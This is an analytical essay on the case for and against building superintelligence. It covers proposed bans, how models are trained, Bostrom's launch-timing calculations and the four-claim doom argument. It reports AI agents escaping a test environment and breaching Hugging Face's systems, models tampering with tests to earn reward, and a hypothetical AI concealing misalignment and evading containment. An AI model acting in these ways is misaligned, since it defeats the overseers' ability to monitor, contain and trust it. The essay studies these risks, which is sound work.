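# Whether to Learn How to Build Superintelligence, and Whether to Use That Knowledge

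## What it means to know how to build a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to running a company. No such system exists. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as skilled humans across the same range of tasks, would probably come first. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build a superintelligence. In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban it, about a year after tens of thousands of people had signed a public statement calling for a prohibition. To decide whether to seek the knowledge of how to build a superintelligence, and whether to use it, society first needs to understand what that knowledge would consist of.

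### Two definitions

The definition just given is based on performance, so applying it means comparing the system with people, task by task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use a close variant, defining superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants a worldwide halt.

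The British *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the danger it poses, without comparing it to human intelligence. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026. Under the bill, a system is a superintelligence if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom through its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". These authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

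Suppose a company builds a system that can only break into computer networks. It finds flaws faster than defenders can repair them, and it could shut down military communications and police dispatch for weeks. ControlAI's wording would make this system a superintelligence, but the performance definition would make it a narrow tool because it cannot do other work, such as drafting a will or diagnosing a rash. Mondaq (2026) recounts a smaller incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, though breaking into a company's servers is far from breaking into a state's.

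Under the danger definition, whether a system counts as a superintelligence depends partly on the defences it faces. If the army and the police repaired their networks, the hacking system would stop being a superintelligence even though it hadn't changed. The definition also concerns what a system can do, whatever it is inclined to do, so on a plain reading it would still cover a vastly capable and perfectly obedient machine. ControlAI's founder, Miotti, goes further in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, describing superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems "which no human can control". On that usage, a controllable superintelligence is a contradiction in terms, so the possibility of building a safe one is ruled out by definition.

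The danger definition is still useful to legislators because a court need not decide whether a machine outthinks people at everything. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American bill from Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence by either performance or danger. Its performance clause sets a low bar, covering systems that match or exceed humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which includes AGI and, on a strict reading, perhaps some products already on sale. The hopes people attach to superintelligence, such as cures for most diseases, presuppose the more demanding performance definition, so knowing how to build the hacking machine would not help achieve them.

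### Understanding, recipe, system and use

The phrase "superintelligence research" can refer to four things. The most ambitious is scientific understanding, a theory of intelligence that explains why one design reasons well and another does not, and predicts what a new system will do before anyone switches it on. The second, more modest, is a recipe that people can follow to produce the system. The third is the built system, which with present technology is a very large file of numbers and the code to run it. The fourth is the system in use, running on chips and connected to people, money and computer networks.

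People can have a recipe for something without understanding how it works, or understand how it works without having a recipe. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before Louis Pasteur showed, around 1860, that living yeast turns the sugar into alcohol. Physicists had worked out how stars fuse hydrogen by 1939, but no fusion plant sells electricity yet.

The line between a built system and a system in use is less clear. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, finished training three models between July and October 2026 and released none of them at the time, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Its staff were already using them, so a model can be in use before it is released. Internal use may matter most, because a system that helps design its successor has large effects even without any customers.

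Anthropic has begun to treat that kind of use separately. Under a trial described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company will not use any model that advances the frontier for research on the next generation's capabilities until 14 days after its training ends. During that time, staff may use the model for security and safety work once they judge it safe to use inside the company. The British bill similarly makes developing a superintelligence one offence and deploying or operating it another.

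### How developers train a model

A language model is a mathematical function. The input is text, cut into fragments called tokens, and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. Between the two stand the weights, adjustable numbers of which the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. Nobody chooses their values by hand. Training goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers choose an architecture, which is the layout of the function, and fill the weights with random numbers. The output at this point is gibberish.
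2. A program feeds the model a passage from an enormous collection of text and code, and checks its probabilities against the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*: zero when *p* is 1, and larger without limit as *p* approaches zero.
3. The program calculates, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the penalty, and moves each weight a little that way. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers call the whole stage pretraining.
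4. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, and by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks, an automatic checker or a human scores the attempts, and the program shifts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.
5. Developers test the result to find out what it can do.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token in pretraining, so a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Methods also improve, so a given capability takes less compute each year. This is called algorithmic progress.

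The recipe for building a model consists of an architecture, data, scoring rules, a training schedule and a great deal of code. No one writes down how to reason at any step, and a team can have every item working without knowing how the finished model arrives at an answer. The team can print all the weights, but a person can learn very little from reading them. As a result, Scher and colleagues point out, no one can set a particular goal in the weights by hand, or state with any certainty how the model would act in situations unlike its training. Testing also has a different role than in older kinds of engineering. Aircraft makers test largely to confirm calculations, but AI developers have no such calculations for most of what a new model can do.

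This ignorance is partial. Developers can forecast the average penalty in step 3 fairly well from the planned compute, but that forecast doesn't let them predict whether the model will lie to its users. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, researchers have also found patterns in some models that correspond to recognisable concepts, and can switch them on.

Knowing how to build a system differs from understanding it, and much of the political argument concerns understanding. Introducing his bill, Sobel told Parliament that no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, as reported in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. That could still be true even if somebody worked out how to build one next year. Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'*,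 similarly complains that the companies' leaders admit they do not fully understand their own technology.

Smaller training runs can give good evidence that a recipe of this sort yields a superintelligence, but a developer cannot be certain without building one. The physicists who designed the first atomic bombs could calculate beforehand, at least roughly, what the device would do, and there is no comparable theory of trained models.

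### Alignment, capability research and safety research

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its makers or users intend, and misaligned if it does not. Step 4 shows why a recipe does not guarantee alignment. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, and the score is only a proxy for the intended goal. A model that gets points when its software passes a set of tests may learn to write good software or to tamper with the tests, since both earn points.

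Capability research produces AI systems that can do more, or do the same with less computation. Safety research is meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and includes work on alignment, methods for monitoring models, and tests for dangerous abilities. A single project can be both, because the first term classifies research by its result and the second by its purpose. The skills also overlap. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from its training and inference teams, to safety and related work during 2026. Capability research is mostly a search for recipes. Safety research more often aims at understanding, though plenty of it also looks for recipes for making a model behave.

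### Where matters stand in late 2026

Many AI laboratories openly say they want to build systems that surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's Superintelligence Labs, wrote in November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving", and in the same post urged the industry to question the assumption that it is inevitable, Common Dreams reported. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied that there was no risk of superintelligence coming and that the danger was the people who control the software. OpenAI has a narrower stated goal, which is to build an AI system by March 2028 that can advance AI research.

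That aim matters because AI systems might help to find the recipe. In the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, a system designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached that point but is giving AI a growing share of its development work. In September 2026, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This figure is the company's own measurement and depends heavily on what counts as leading.

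An outside estimate followed on 5 November from METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, which had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

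The 80% figure deserves less confidence than the 1.9 figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers, which is a sign of how valuable a recipe is. Human researchers remain in charge of the work. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stressed METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

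How far this goes is disputed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress that is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, and plausibly because of AI. The company had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, adds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it will compound is very uncertain, because the measured gains come from tasks that are easy to score. But even a slower trend would widen the gap between having a recipe and understanding it, and people could end up with a working recipe that they neither wrote nor understood.

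### The two questions

The first question is whether society should try to learn how to build a superintelligence, which mainly means finding the recipe. The second is whether society should build and use the system if it had the recipe. Someone can answer yes or no to each, which gives four positions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would learn how to build superintelligence and use that knowledge carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how people build it, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. The question for him is therefore how to build it as well as whether to. He writes of "powerful AI" more often than of superintelligence. He wants the industry to slow down but considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable.

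Scher and colleagues want no one to learn how to build superintelligence, or to build it, until it is safe. Their draft agreement restricts large training runs and research into better algorithms, potentially for decades. The halt would last as long as researchers need to solve the critical problems of alignment. Scher and colleagues therefore support work on understanding AI, but they don't want anyone to look for how to build superintelligence in the meantime.

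A society could also try to learn how to build a superintelligence but choose not to build one, perhaps as insurance against a rival. This position has no well-known advocate. Anthropic's 14-day trial is only faintly similar, because it involved a short wait before one kind of use, not a decision against building a superintelligence.

The remaining combination is to let others work out how to build superintelligence, then build it once their recipe is published, bought or stolen. Hardly anyone defends this as a principle, but a government that funded no frontier research and planned to adopt the results of others' work would be following it.

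## The benefits of superintelligence and the cost of delay

The main argument for building a superintelligence is that it could prevent many deaths, chiefly by speeding up medical research. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from ageing and disease. If a superintelligence could prevent much of this, each year of delay means the deaths of people it would have saved. That is a reason to hurry, but the same system might kill everyone, so deciding whether to build it requires weighing both dangers in the same units.

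The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about this trade-off for more than two decades. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve. He argued that it could use advanced nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) to end disease and poverty, and could give people indefinite lifespans by reversing ageing. He also warned that its makers might build it to serve only themselves, or that a well-meaning team might give it a badly chosen goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, which it would pursue at humanity's expense.

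In 2003, Bostrom argued for speed on the basis of the order in which inventions arrive. Advanced nanotechnology could produce terrible weapons. If superintelligence comes first, it can help people manage nanotechnology safely. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it and then survive the arrival of superintelligence. Bostrom concluded that the overall risk is lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". The argument assumes that the danger of superintelligence is much the same whenever it arrives. If a decade of safety research would make the launch much less dangerous, waiting could still be the better choice, and deciding whether it is requires quantitative estimates.

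### The surgery analogy

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) offers a way to weigh the risks of building superintelligence against the cost of delay. It compares the decision to whether to operate on a patient with severe heart disease. Bostrom prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use, because a roulette player risks death for no good reason. Without an operation, the heart patient will probably die within months. The operation might be fatal, but success would bring many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the odds, how fast the disease is advancing, and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

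Bostrom uses the analogy to reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a worldwide ban on superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that without superintelligence, everyone will still die within a few decades.

That answer holds for everyone now alive but not for humanity, which continues through future generations. The paper takes a person-affecting view, on which an outcome matters only through its effects on particular people, here those alive today. It leaves future generations for later work and sets aside what it calls arcane considerations, such as whether digital minds have moral status.

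### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, the choice is between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. He estimates that people alive today have about 40 years left on average by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that risk, people would live for about 1,400 years on average.

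Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives each person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The result depends heavily on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to treat, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

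The general formula also allows for the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁) / (*q*₁ · *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ is the risk after a successful launch. With a constant yearly risk *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. The value of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. The fraction divides the value of the life people would give up, *q*₀/*m*₀, by the value of the life they would gain, *q*₁/*m*₁. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit in the 60-year case would double to 67%. In the 1,400-year case it would rise only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because the life people would give up is already a small fraction of the life they would gain.

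### Choosing when to launch

A society could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls exponentially, so that after *t* years it is *P* = *p*₀e^(−*kt*), where *k* is the rate of safety progress.

Suppose the risk now stands at *P*, and consider waiting one more year. Count a successful launch as worth 1. Waiting lowers the risk by about *kP*, and each person also gets another year of ordinary life, which is worth *m*₁ on this scale. Against that, each person has a chance *m*₀ of dying during the year and missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − *P*. Waiting stops paying when the gain equals the loss:

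*kP* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *P*), which gives *P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*).

The best policy is to wait until the risk has fallen to that level, or to launch immediately if it is already lower. Bostrom derives the same rule in his Appendix A by finding the launch date that maximises expected years of life. If *k* is zero, meaning that waiting never makes the launch safer, the formula reduces to 1 − *m*₁/*m*₀, which is the 97% limit again.

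If *k* is 0.1, meaning that the risk falls by 9.5% a year, and the starting risk is 50%, the threshold is (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.1), or about 19%. The risk takes about nine and a half years to fall that far. These and the other worked figures below are new calculations using Bostrom's formula. The paper's table of waiting times has a column for a fall of 10% a year, for which the Appendix A formula gives 9.4 years. Both waiting times fit Bostrom's remark that the best delay is typically a single-digit number of years.

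In this example, an immediate launch gives each person 700 expected years, and waiting nine and a half years raises that to about 900. Reducing the risk to 1% would take 39 years. In the model, most people now alive would have died by then, and the expectation would be about 546 years. A society that waited that long would therefore do worse for its present members than one that launched at once and accepted a 50% chance of extinction.

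The wait depends on the speed of safety progress in a surprising way. These are the results for a starting risk of 50%:

| Yearly fall in risk | *k* | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 69% | none |
| 5% | 0.05 | 32% | 8.7 years |
| 9.5% | 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 39% | 0.5 | 4.6% | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 2.3 | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting reduces the risk so little. At 1% a year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, while each person has a 2.5% chance of dying that year. Very fast progress also favours an early launch because most of the risk is soon gone. The best launch date is latest at intermediate rates, when each year of waiting reduces the risk enough to be worthwhile but the work takes many years. But if safety research achieves nothing and the starting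 risk is above 97%, the best choice is never to launch.

The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes a constant 1/40 risk of death, so 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual rate is about 0.75% (62 million deaths among a little over 8 billion people). Most deaths occur in old age, so a population with an average of 40 years left loses relatively few members in the first decade. Putting 0.75% into the formula lowers the launch threshold from 19% to about 6% and lengthens the wait from nine and a half years to about 21. The death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, so the best wait is somewhere between those two lengths. This correction may add several years to the modest delays that the paper recommends, but it doesn't overturn the argument.

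### Discounting, quality of life and the worst-off

Many economists give less weight to benefits that come later. If people discount future years at 3%, the centuries after a successful launch lose most of their value, while dying soon is still nearly as bad. In the example, the best wait before launching therefore grows from 9.5 years to 11.6.

The better life would be after the launch, the shorter the best wait. If each year would be twice as good as a year now, the best wait in the example falls from 11.6 years to 6.7. Bostrom points out that this effect has a limit. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, the best wait would still be about three and a half years, because anyone who dies in a failed launch would not live to benefit.

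Discounting can also shorten the best wait once the calculation includes quality of life, because an impatient person wants to start the better life sooner. If life after the launch is twice as good, the best wait is 9.3 years without discounting and 6.7 years with it.

In the model so far, 1,400 years are exactly 35 times as good as 40. Few people value life that way. Most would refuse a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom therefore adds diminishing returns, so that ten extra years are worth more to someone with 30 than to someone with 1,390. With a typical value from health economics, the 6.7 years increase to about eight and a half. His more elaborate models let the pace of safety research vary over time. Based on them, he advises reaching the capability quickly and then pausing before full use.

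These averages hide sharp conflicts between people. With the same 50% starting risk and *k* = 0.1, and no discounting, someone with five years left to live does best if the launch happens today, while someone with 60 years left does best if it happens in 13 years. People who are ill, poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain than those who are comfortable.

Prioritarianism is the view that society should give extra weight to the interests of the worst-off. Bostrom argues that it favours launching superintelligence earlier, since the old and the sick may not live to benefit from a later, safer launch. He notes that people in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

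Prioritarianism favours speed less clearly if the young count as worse off than the old. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that adds little. An early launch would then risk a serious loss for the young while offering the old almost nothing, so the best launch date would be much later. He rejects this view because old age today usually brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure.

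He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over as evidence that the old do value more life. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most a month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. The finding counts against the full-cup view. It also suggests that many old and sick people would not risk much of their remaining time for better health alone, so even for them the argument must rest mostly on the promise of extra years.

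### Counting future generations

An impersonal view also counts the value of possible future lives, whoever would live them. That makes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, far worse than the deaths of 8 billion people. Bostrom took this view in *Astronomical Waste*, also from 2003. The paper estimates that, for a utilitarian, lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If humanity could flourish for a billion years or longer, one per cent of that is at least 10 million years, so a pause of a few decades would be a very small loss by comparison.

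The view does not imply waiting forever, because other dangers threaten humanity in the meantime. Bostrom's 2003 point about nanotechnology is an example. D. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom summarises, weighs the one-off risk of launching against this background risk. The best time to launch is when another year of safety research raises humanity's chance of surviving the launch by the same proportion as another year of background danger lowers its chance of surviving until then. If the background risk of extinction is, for illustration, 0.1% a year, and the starting risk and *k* stay at 50% and 0.1, the best wait is 39 years, by which time the launch risk is about 1%. With that wait, people alive today would lose about 350 of the 900 expected years that the person-affecting optimum would give them.

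Someone might also hold a mixture of the two views. If each person values humanity's survival as much as one further 1,400-year life of their own, and we ignore the background risk, the best wait rises from 9.5 years to about 17.5, and the acceptable risk falls from 19% to about 9%. So even a modest concern for posterity changes the answer more than any refinement to the person-affecting model does.

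### Objections to the sum

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, a longtime admirer of Bostrom, objects that the paper's models count only the welfare of people alive today, whereas real people care about much else. He himself cares about future generations, which the models leave out. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept the trade. He thinks that if they were asked what risk of being killed by AI they would take for a life of 1,000 years, they would probably say less than 1%.

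He cites no survey for that guess. People may also answer differently when the question includes their own ageing and death, as the surgery analogy does. Even so, the objection shows a limit of the models, which calculate what would be best for people with given life expectancies and attitudes to risk. Many people may want something else, such as for their species to continue.

Bostrom says that grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but that the young might equally accept an earlier one for their parents' sake, so these concerns for others roughly cancel. That argument covers only people who already exist. A wish for humanity to outlive them all also favors a later launch, and no matching wish favors an earlier one.

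Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He says Bostrom claims that society should hurry, but retreats to claiming that this would follow if only existing people counted. Häggström is especially alarmed that the paper sometimes recommends immediate launch at a 95% risk of doom, and that it never mentions consent.

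The 95% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because in the basic timing model immediate launch at that risk is best only if safety research would cut the danger by less than about 0.06% a year, which would make waiting almost useless. The criticism of the paper's presentation is stronger. In its conclusion, the paper states without qualification that surgery is the right analogy for developing superintelligence, although it limits its scope to "existing people" in the subtitle and denies in the same conclusion that the analysis supports any particular policy.

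Bostrom has replied online to similar criticism, saying that he does not hold the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethics, and that philosophers should work out what each part implies. He adds that governments behave more as if they were serving their present citizens than everyone who might ever live. This is a fair defence of writing the paper, but it also implies that a decision about superintelligence should rest on more than the paper's calculation.

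Another objection is that the calculation would favour a few long-lived survivors. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies in the launch. Suppose 100 people have 40 years left each, or 4,000 years in total. If a launch were certain to kill 97 of them and give the other three 1,400 years each, the total would rise to 4,200. Almost anyone would call that launch an atrocity, but it counts as an improvement if life expectancy is the only measure.

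Bostrom answers that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. He also suggests that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are identical, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes in themselves. The later models allow for diminishing returns, but the value he uses for these, taken from health economics, lowers the 97% limit only to about 93% when applied to plain years of life.

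The comparison is also awkward for him because anyone who cares at all about what comes afterwards should think a 97% chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain massacre of 97% of people. Three survivors in a hundred could still rebuild a civilisation, whereas a 97% chance of extinction would probably leave nobody to do so.

### Would superintelligence deliver the benefits?

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, disputes the assumption behind everything so far, that a superintelligence that doesn't kill people will save them. Problems such as poverty and climate change are hard largely because huge numbers of people and states, each following their own short-term interests, would have to act differently. A cleverer plan wouldn't by itself persuade them to do so. The plan would also have to be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time,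 and there may be no such plan.

The draft also argues that people may not be able to build the most useful system. A machine with every possible intellectual ability might need enormous computing power and take too long to find answers. A more limited machine could work faster but might lack an ability the problem requires. Much of the draft's evidence on the weaknesses of AI systems dates from 2024 or earlier, so it is a weak guide to what can be built now, though the point about coordination does not depend on it.

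How much superintelligence would help depends on the problem. Ageing and cancer look more like scientific problems than climate change does, and they account for a large share of daily deaths. But medicine also depends on getting treatments to patients. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although existing drugs cure most cases. A superintelligence might discover a treatment for ageing that reached only those who could pay for it.

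The go/no-go calculation can include this doubt. Suppose that, if humanity survives the launch, there is only a 10% chance that superintelligence gives people the 1,400 years, and that otherwise they live the 40 years they would have had anyway. Life expectancy after a launch that humanity survives is then 176 years, and the acceptable risk of doom falls from 97% to 77%. If the chance is 1%, the acceptable risk is 25%. Launching can therefore be justified even when the benefits are quite doubtful, but not at the extreme levels of risk that drew attention to the paper.

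Slow delivery matters less. If everyone had to wait ten years for the new medicine after a successful launch, the limit would still be about 96%, because the eventual gain is so large.

The sum includes only two outcomes, universal death and long life for all, so it leaves out any outcome worse than dying. The 2003 paper warned of a superintelligence that serves only its makers. Most people might then live for a very long time in conditions they would not have chosen, and a longer life would add to the harm.

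### Narrower AI as a substitute

The argument also depends on superintelligence being the only route to much longer lives. Specialised AI systems already predict protein structures, and similar tools might help researchers treat ageing without superintelligence. If these tools and ordinary medicine doubled the remaining 40 years of life to 80, the best wait in the earlier example would grow from 9.5 years to about 15.6. If they achieved the full 1,400 years, *m*₀ would equal *m*₁, the launch threshold would be zero, and a longer life would no longer be a reason to launch.

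Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough could push the best launch date back considerably, even before it arrives, as long as people can foresee it. If they were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they might reasonably wait 50 years for a safer launch, because no more of them would die in those 50 years than die in about ten years now.

He doubts that such relief will come soon. New treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people, and weaker AI systems might raise death rates first, for instance by helping someone make biological weapons. He also argues that even if people stopped dying, it could be best to launch eventually, provided life afterwards would be much better and people were somewhat impatient for it.

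The paper estimates how a breakthrough would change the launch date but not how probable one is. That probability matters a great deal for its main claim, because the harm of delay is the number of deaths that only a superintelligence could prevent. A government could reduce that number by funding ageing research and narrow medical AI, whether or not it meant to build a superintelligence later.

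## The risk of catastrophe as a reason not to build

The advice from Bostrom's calculation depends on the probability of doom someone puts into it. Yudkowsky and Soares put that probability close to 100%. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding of AI would kill everyone on Earth.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, traces the argument that superintelligence would be catastrophic to how developers train models, which doesn't let anyone set a model's goals by hand. Training a system to succeed also tends to make it act as though it wants to succeed, much as a chess program defends its queen because doing so wins games. Developers can reward good behaviour, but the goals behind it may lead to different behaviour in new surroundings. Yudkowsky and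 Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children but produced people who crave ice cream. They argue that a superintelligence with similarly stray goals would have little use for humans and would easily win a war against them.

### Four claims

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, used the book to test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a safety argument well enough to act on it. They split the book's argument into four claims, all of which have to be true:

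1. Reachable: present techniques can produce a superintelligence, because capability grows with compute and data and no barrier stops it short.
2. Unaligned: the system's goals do not protect human survival. Developers can neither specify nor inspect those goals, power is useful for almost any goal, and mere indifference to people is enough to kill them.
3. Overpowers: the system gains a decisive advantage over humanity and escapes attempts to contain it.
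4. Irreversible: the first lethal failure is final, and the system hides its misalignment until people have already lost control.

The evidence for Reachable is mostly that models have improved across many benchmarks as developers used more compute and data. Barrett and colleagues accept that this trend has held so far, but doubt that anyone can assume it will continue to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares add that no law of physics keeps machines below the human level, which is a good reason to think superintelligence is possible but little evidence about whether present techniques can reach it.

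Unaligned has some experimental support. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, because it had learned a different goal that fitted the training equally well. Researchers disagree about whether large language models go wrong in the same way. The claim that power helps with almost any goal rests on theoretical work by Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom. Theory can show that money and computing power would be useful to a system, but not how hard a trained model will try to get them. Barrett and colleagues treat power-seeking as a simplification that is "true enough" for systems trained by reinforcement learning, which seems to overstate the evidence.

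The claim that an AI system could overpower humanity has the weakest support. Barrett and colleagues list analyses, few of them peer-reviewed, of how a system could gain leverage through computer networks, money and human go-betweens. They also list research showing that AI systems act faster than institutions can respond. Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. AI companies could guard their models' weights better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could monitor more capable ones for signs of malice.

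Biology is also a physical obstacle. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares making a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligent system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Xing's objection is strong against a system slightly cleverer than people, but weaker against one that can run thousands of attempts through many helpers.

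The first half of Irreversible is true by definition, since nobody recovers from extinction. The second half, that there would be no usable warning, is open to dispute. Barrett and colleagues support this claim with evidence that current models can recognise the situation they are in, and with the reasoning that a misaligned system would gain by hiding its aims until it could win. Kraus finds the book's illustration unconvincing, in which an AI called Sable starts a plague that lasts for years and nobody suspects an AI. Investigators took only days to trace the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to AI agents, so at least clumsy misbehaviour gives warning.

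### Multiplying the claims

If someone finds each of the four claims 80% likely, the probability that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or 41%. So a person can find every step of the argument convincing and still think the conclusion is probably false. Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. For the four claims to produce that figure, each would need to be about 99.9% likely.

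The first claim, Reachable, is however not relevant to a decision about building. If present techniques cannot produce a superintelligence, an attempt to build one will fail and kill nobody. Doubts about Reachable make a ban less urgent without making a superintelligence any safer. Someone who could build the system should therefore multiply only the other three probabilities, which gives 0.8³, or 51%.

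The multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(unaligned) × *P*(overpowers, if unaligned) × *P*(irreversible, if both)

People often estimate the probability of each claim separately and multiply the results. If the claims share a cause, this can greatly understate the chance that all of them are true. A sudden jump in capability would be such a cause, because it would make alignment methods tested on weaker systems less reliable, leave defences out of date and shorten any warning. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a jump, and each of the three claims is 90% likely if it happens and 30% likely if it doesn't. Each claim is then 60% likely overall, and multiplying those figures gives 22%. The correct probability that all three are true is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.3³, or 38%.

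Yudkowsky described this kind of mistake in *The multiple stage fallacy*. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to become the Republican candidate, gave him roughly even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%. Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably estimated the odds at the later stages from what he believed at the start. A candidate who had survived the first five stages would be stronger than Silver first assumed, so his odds at the sixth should be better than even.

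The four claims also describe only one route to disaster. Barrett and colleagues note that the book's framing leaves out catastrophes from weaker systems, for example through malicious users or the slow decay of institutions. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that counting several routes can exaggerate the danger, just as multiplying the claims' probabilities can understate it. Five independent routes at 20% each give a 67% chance of disaster, but if the true figure for each is 5%, the chance is 23%.

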